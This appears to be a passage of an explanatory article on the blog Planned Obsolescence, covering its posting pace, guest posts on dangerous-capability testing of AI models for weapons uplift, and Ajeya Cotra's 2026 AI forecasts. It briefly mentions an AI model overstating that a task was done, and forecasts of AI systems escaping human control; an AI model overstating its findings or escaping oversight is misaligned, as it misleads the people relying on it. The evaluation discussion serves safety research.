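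In March 2026, Piper (2026) returned to the subject in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, asking what had become of the promised scientific progress. In a related discussion with her, The Argument, which published the piece, distinguished several things people mean by AI curing cancer. Google's Demis Hassabis means specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and could help scientists develop treatments gradually. Anthropic's Dario Amodei means models that train better models until one can solve everything. Piper's 2023 argument was of Amodei's kind, so slow results from AlphaFold are weak evidence against it. A fair test would need AI that can do everything a medical researcher does.

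## Publishing pace, guest posts and the move to Substack

Piper made her original case on Planned Obsolescence but published her 2026 article on cancer in The Argument. By then, she and Cotra had written nothing for the blog in more than two years. They had expected to post often and gave "a pretty high post volume" as their reason for not cross-posting everything to the EA Forum, but they didn't say how many posts that meant.

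| Date in 2023 | Posts | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Seven launch posts | – |
| 30 March | *Is it time for a pause?* | 3 |
| 4 April | *AIs accelerating AI research* | 5 |
| 12 April | *Continuous doesn't mean slow* | 8 |
| 1 May | *The costs of caution* | 19 |
| 6 June | *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* | 36 |
| 29 August | *Language models surprised us* | 84 |
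| 10 October | *Scale, schlep, and systems* | 42 |

These dates are for the audio versions on Cotra and Piper's podcast feed. The audio could have come out later than the text, but their entry in the Ghost directory lists the same date for the October post.

Ten of the fourteen posts came out in the first 16 days, seven of them at once. The other four came out over the next six months. In the spring, the blog published much faster than its overall average of one post a fortnight, and from May onwards it published much more slowly.

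### Two guest posts on dangerous capabilities

The next post appeared on 20 August 2024, more than ten months later. It was a guest post by Luca Righetti, who wrote a second one on 21 November. Tom Davidson had earlier written a guest post, the one about a lab multiplying its workforce. Righetti had joined Open Philanthropy in December 2021, according to the foundation's profile of him, and had earlier advised the British government's Office for AI. He is now a senior research fellow at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, where he leads a team studying national security risks from advanced AI, according to GovAI's profile.

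In the August post, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) imagined the head of an AI company who wants to know whether its newest model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model excels in a biology exam, but critics reply that it is only repeating what anyone could look up. The company then tries harder questions, as Britain's AI Safety Institute had done. In the institute's tests, the best models matched biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could search the internet. But a model that knows the facts may still be unable to get an experiment to work. When the start-up FutureHouse tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had failed, they did much worse than a PhD-level researcher.

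A company whose model fails the test can relax for now. But if next year's model passes, a sceptic can still say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it. Righetti complained that passing such a test settles very little, even though failing it is reassuring. Companies therefore keep making the tests slightly harder. He worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause or other expensive precautions.

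Righetti proposed starting from a test that would convince people and working backwards. In his example, beginners would get $50,000 each, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months to produce a relatively harmless virus. Half would have AI mentors and the other half only the internet. He accepted that this exact trial might be impractical or unethical. He also left open what share of participants would have to succeed before a company should act, whether 5 percent or 50.

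One objection on LessWrong was that a lack of manual skill is a weak defence, because many people have worked in a laboratory and could teach the basics. Another was that if both groups did well, AI would have made little difference, and putting safeguards on models wouldn't reduce the danger much. That is a fair point, and interpreting the trial would require looking at both the gap between the groups, which measures what AI adds, and the success rate without AI, which measures how bad things already are.

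Righetti also disclosed in a footnote that Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, had funded the FutureHouse test, and that Cotra, "who edits this blog", had investigated the grant.

In November, Righetti applied the same reasoning to a real model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. OpenAI had concluded that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because novices would lack laboratory skills. The company hadn't finished its hands-on study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that these tests could support the conclusion only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly failed them.

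On the first test, which involved correcting laboratory procedures, the model scored 81 percent, while human experts with internet access scored about 79. On the second, a nearly finished version of the model scored 69 percent, and OpenAI gave no expert score. Only the third test, on DNA cloning, showed a clear gap. The model scored 39 percent, and experts with specialised software scored 60. The software may not explain much of that gap, because the model's score didn't clearly improve when the US AI Safety Institute gave it similar tools. Righetti couldn't tell whether o1-preview was over OpenAI's line for high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could either, but he credited the company with publishing enough detail for an outsider to check.

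In August, he had imagined a model passing a troubleshooting test "next year". Within weeks, OpenAI released one that matched the experts on such a test. This supports his worry about how quickly tests stop being useful, though it doesn't mean that o1-preview was dangerous.

### The long gap and the new jobs

Cotra and Piper don't appear to have given a public reason for the slowdown. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described her working life in these years in some detail, but she was talking about Open Philanthropy rather than the blog.

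Cotra took over the foundation's technical AI safety grants in late 2023, after everyone who had worked on them had left. She wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, instead of trusting that a good researcher with the right concerns would do something useful. Each grant therefore took a lot of effort. The clearest result was a call for proposals for harder tests of AI agents, which led to about $25 million in grants, including the one to FutureHouse. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, had left, and she missed arguing with him about the substance of her work. By the middle of 2024 she was burning out, and in September she began four months' leave.

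Cotra did some writing during her leave but hasn't published most of it. Near the end of the leave, she planned to start a Substack about AI and effective altruism and see where it went. She instead went back to Open Philanthropy to help Emily Oehlsen, the new head of its work on catastrophic risks. At the time of the interview she was doing a work trial at METR, which she later joined. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Cotra described it as trying to be the world's early warning system for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

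Piper also changed jobs. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* (2025) lists her among the first staff writers at The Argument, a liberal magazine that Jerusalem Demsas founded. She covers AI, technology, science and politics, according to the magazine.

### The return on Substack

The blog came back at the start of 2026. In *Self-sufficient AI*, which appeared on the EA Forum on 5 January, Cotra (2026) told readers that Planned Obsolescence had moved to Substack. The exact day of the move is unclear, but it falls between Righetti's second post and that announcement. Cotra called the blog "an occasional newsletter", which was much more modest than the plan of 2023. The EA Forum's staff now cross-post pieces from it with her permission.

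The announcement describes the newsletter as "edited by Ajeya Cotra" and doesn't mention Piper, although the original description named both as the main writers. Reletter, a newsletter directory, also lists only Cotra as an author. Piper therefore seems to have no continuing role, though she may never have formally left.

Cotra wrote at least five posts between early January and early April. In *Self-sufficient AI*, she proposed replacing the vague term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with the idea of a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots they need, could keep growing if every human died. She thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes it might never happen, debated her in Asterisk (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

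On 12 February, Cotra (2026) argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who disagree about AI risk now agree that AGI is close, and that their underlying disagreement is about how fast it would then transform physical technology. She had seen something similar on a panel in 2024, where about seven of the ten panellists expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030, yet eight thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. Cotra published her six milestones for automation on 3 April. The other posts from these months were a set of predictions and an early correction to them, and she returned to the predictions on 14 August. She published her estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's researchers in November.

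### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra made her predictions on 14 January, after checking her forecasts for 2025. She had slightly overestimated benchmark scores and badly underestimated revenue. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion by December, but the survey's organisers put the figure at $30.5 billion. Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion.

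Cotra also forecast the longest "time horizon" that METR would report by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that pace the record would reach slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress might recently have sped up. She gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

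Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model and had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. At the low end, hardly anything would have changed since January, while the high end already exceeded the range she had thought likely for December.

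Cotra therefore didn't take the 12 hours literally and put more weight on the tasks themselves. The test set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. If 12 hours was about right, even the old rate of doubling over the remaining ten months would bring the horizon to roughly 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra now guessed it would be more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

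Cotra also wondered whether the measure would still be meaningful for tasks that long. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split up, and might amount to a collection of shorter tasks, just as a test with a hundred sums is a hundred short exercises. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some acting as managers. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

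In the January post, Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) scored all ten as they stood on 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80 percent) | Status | Harder task (20 percent) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
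| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, but possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much better, original game | Not done |
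| Maths | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

She had a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, but sometimes overruled them. Fable's first answer was that AI had already produced the four-minute video. When she asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

The maths results were the clearest. Several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with formally checked proofs. Cotra was ready to count the journal paper as done too, until people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write it. She decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. She didn't think AI had planned a wedding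 from start to finish yet, because she was sure she would have heard about the first one.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. The count alone only weakly supports this. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of December, or three by mid-August at an even pace. By her count there were two definite successes and one probable one, so whether AI was ahead of schedule by this measure depends on how one counts the journal paper.

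In January, she had also given a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5 percent chance that a population of AI systems would permanently escape human control. She didn't think the August results should automatically raise these figures. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI systems are disproportionately good at such tasks.
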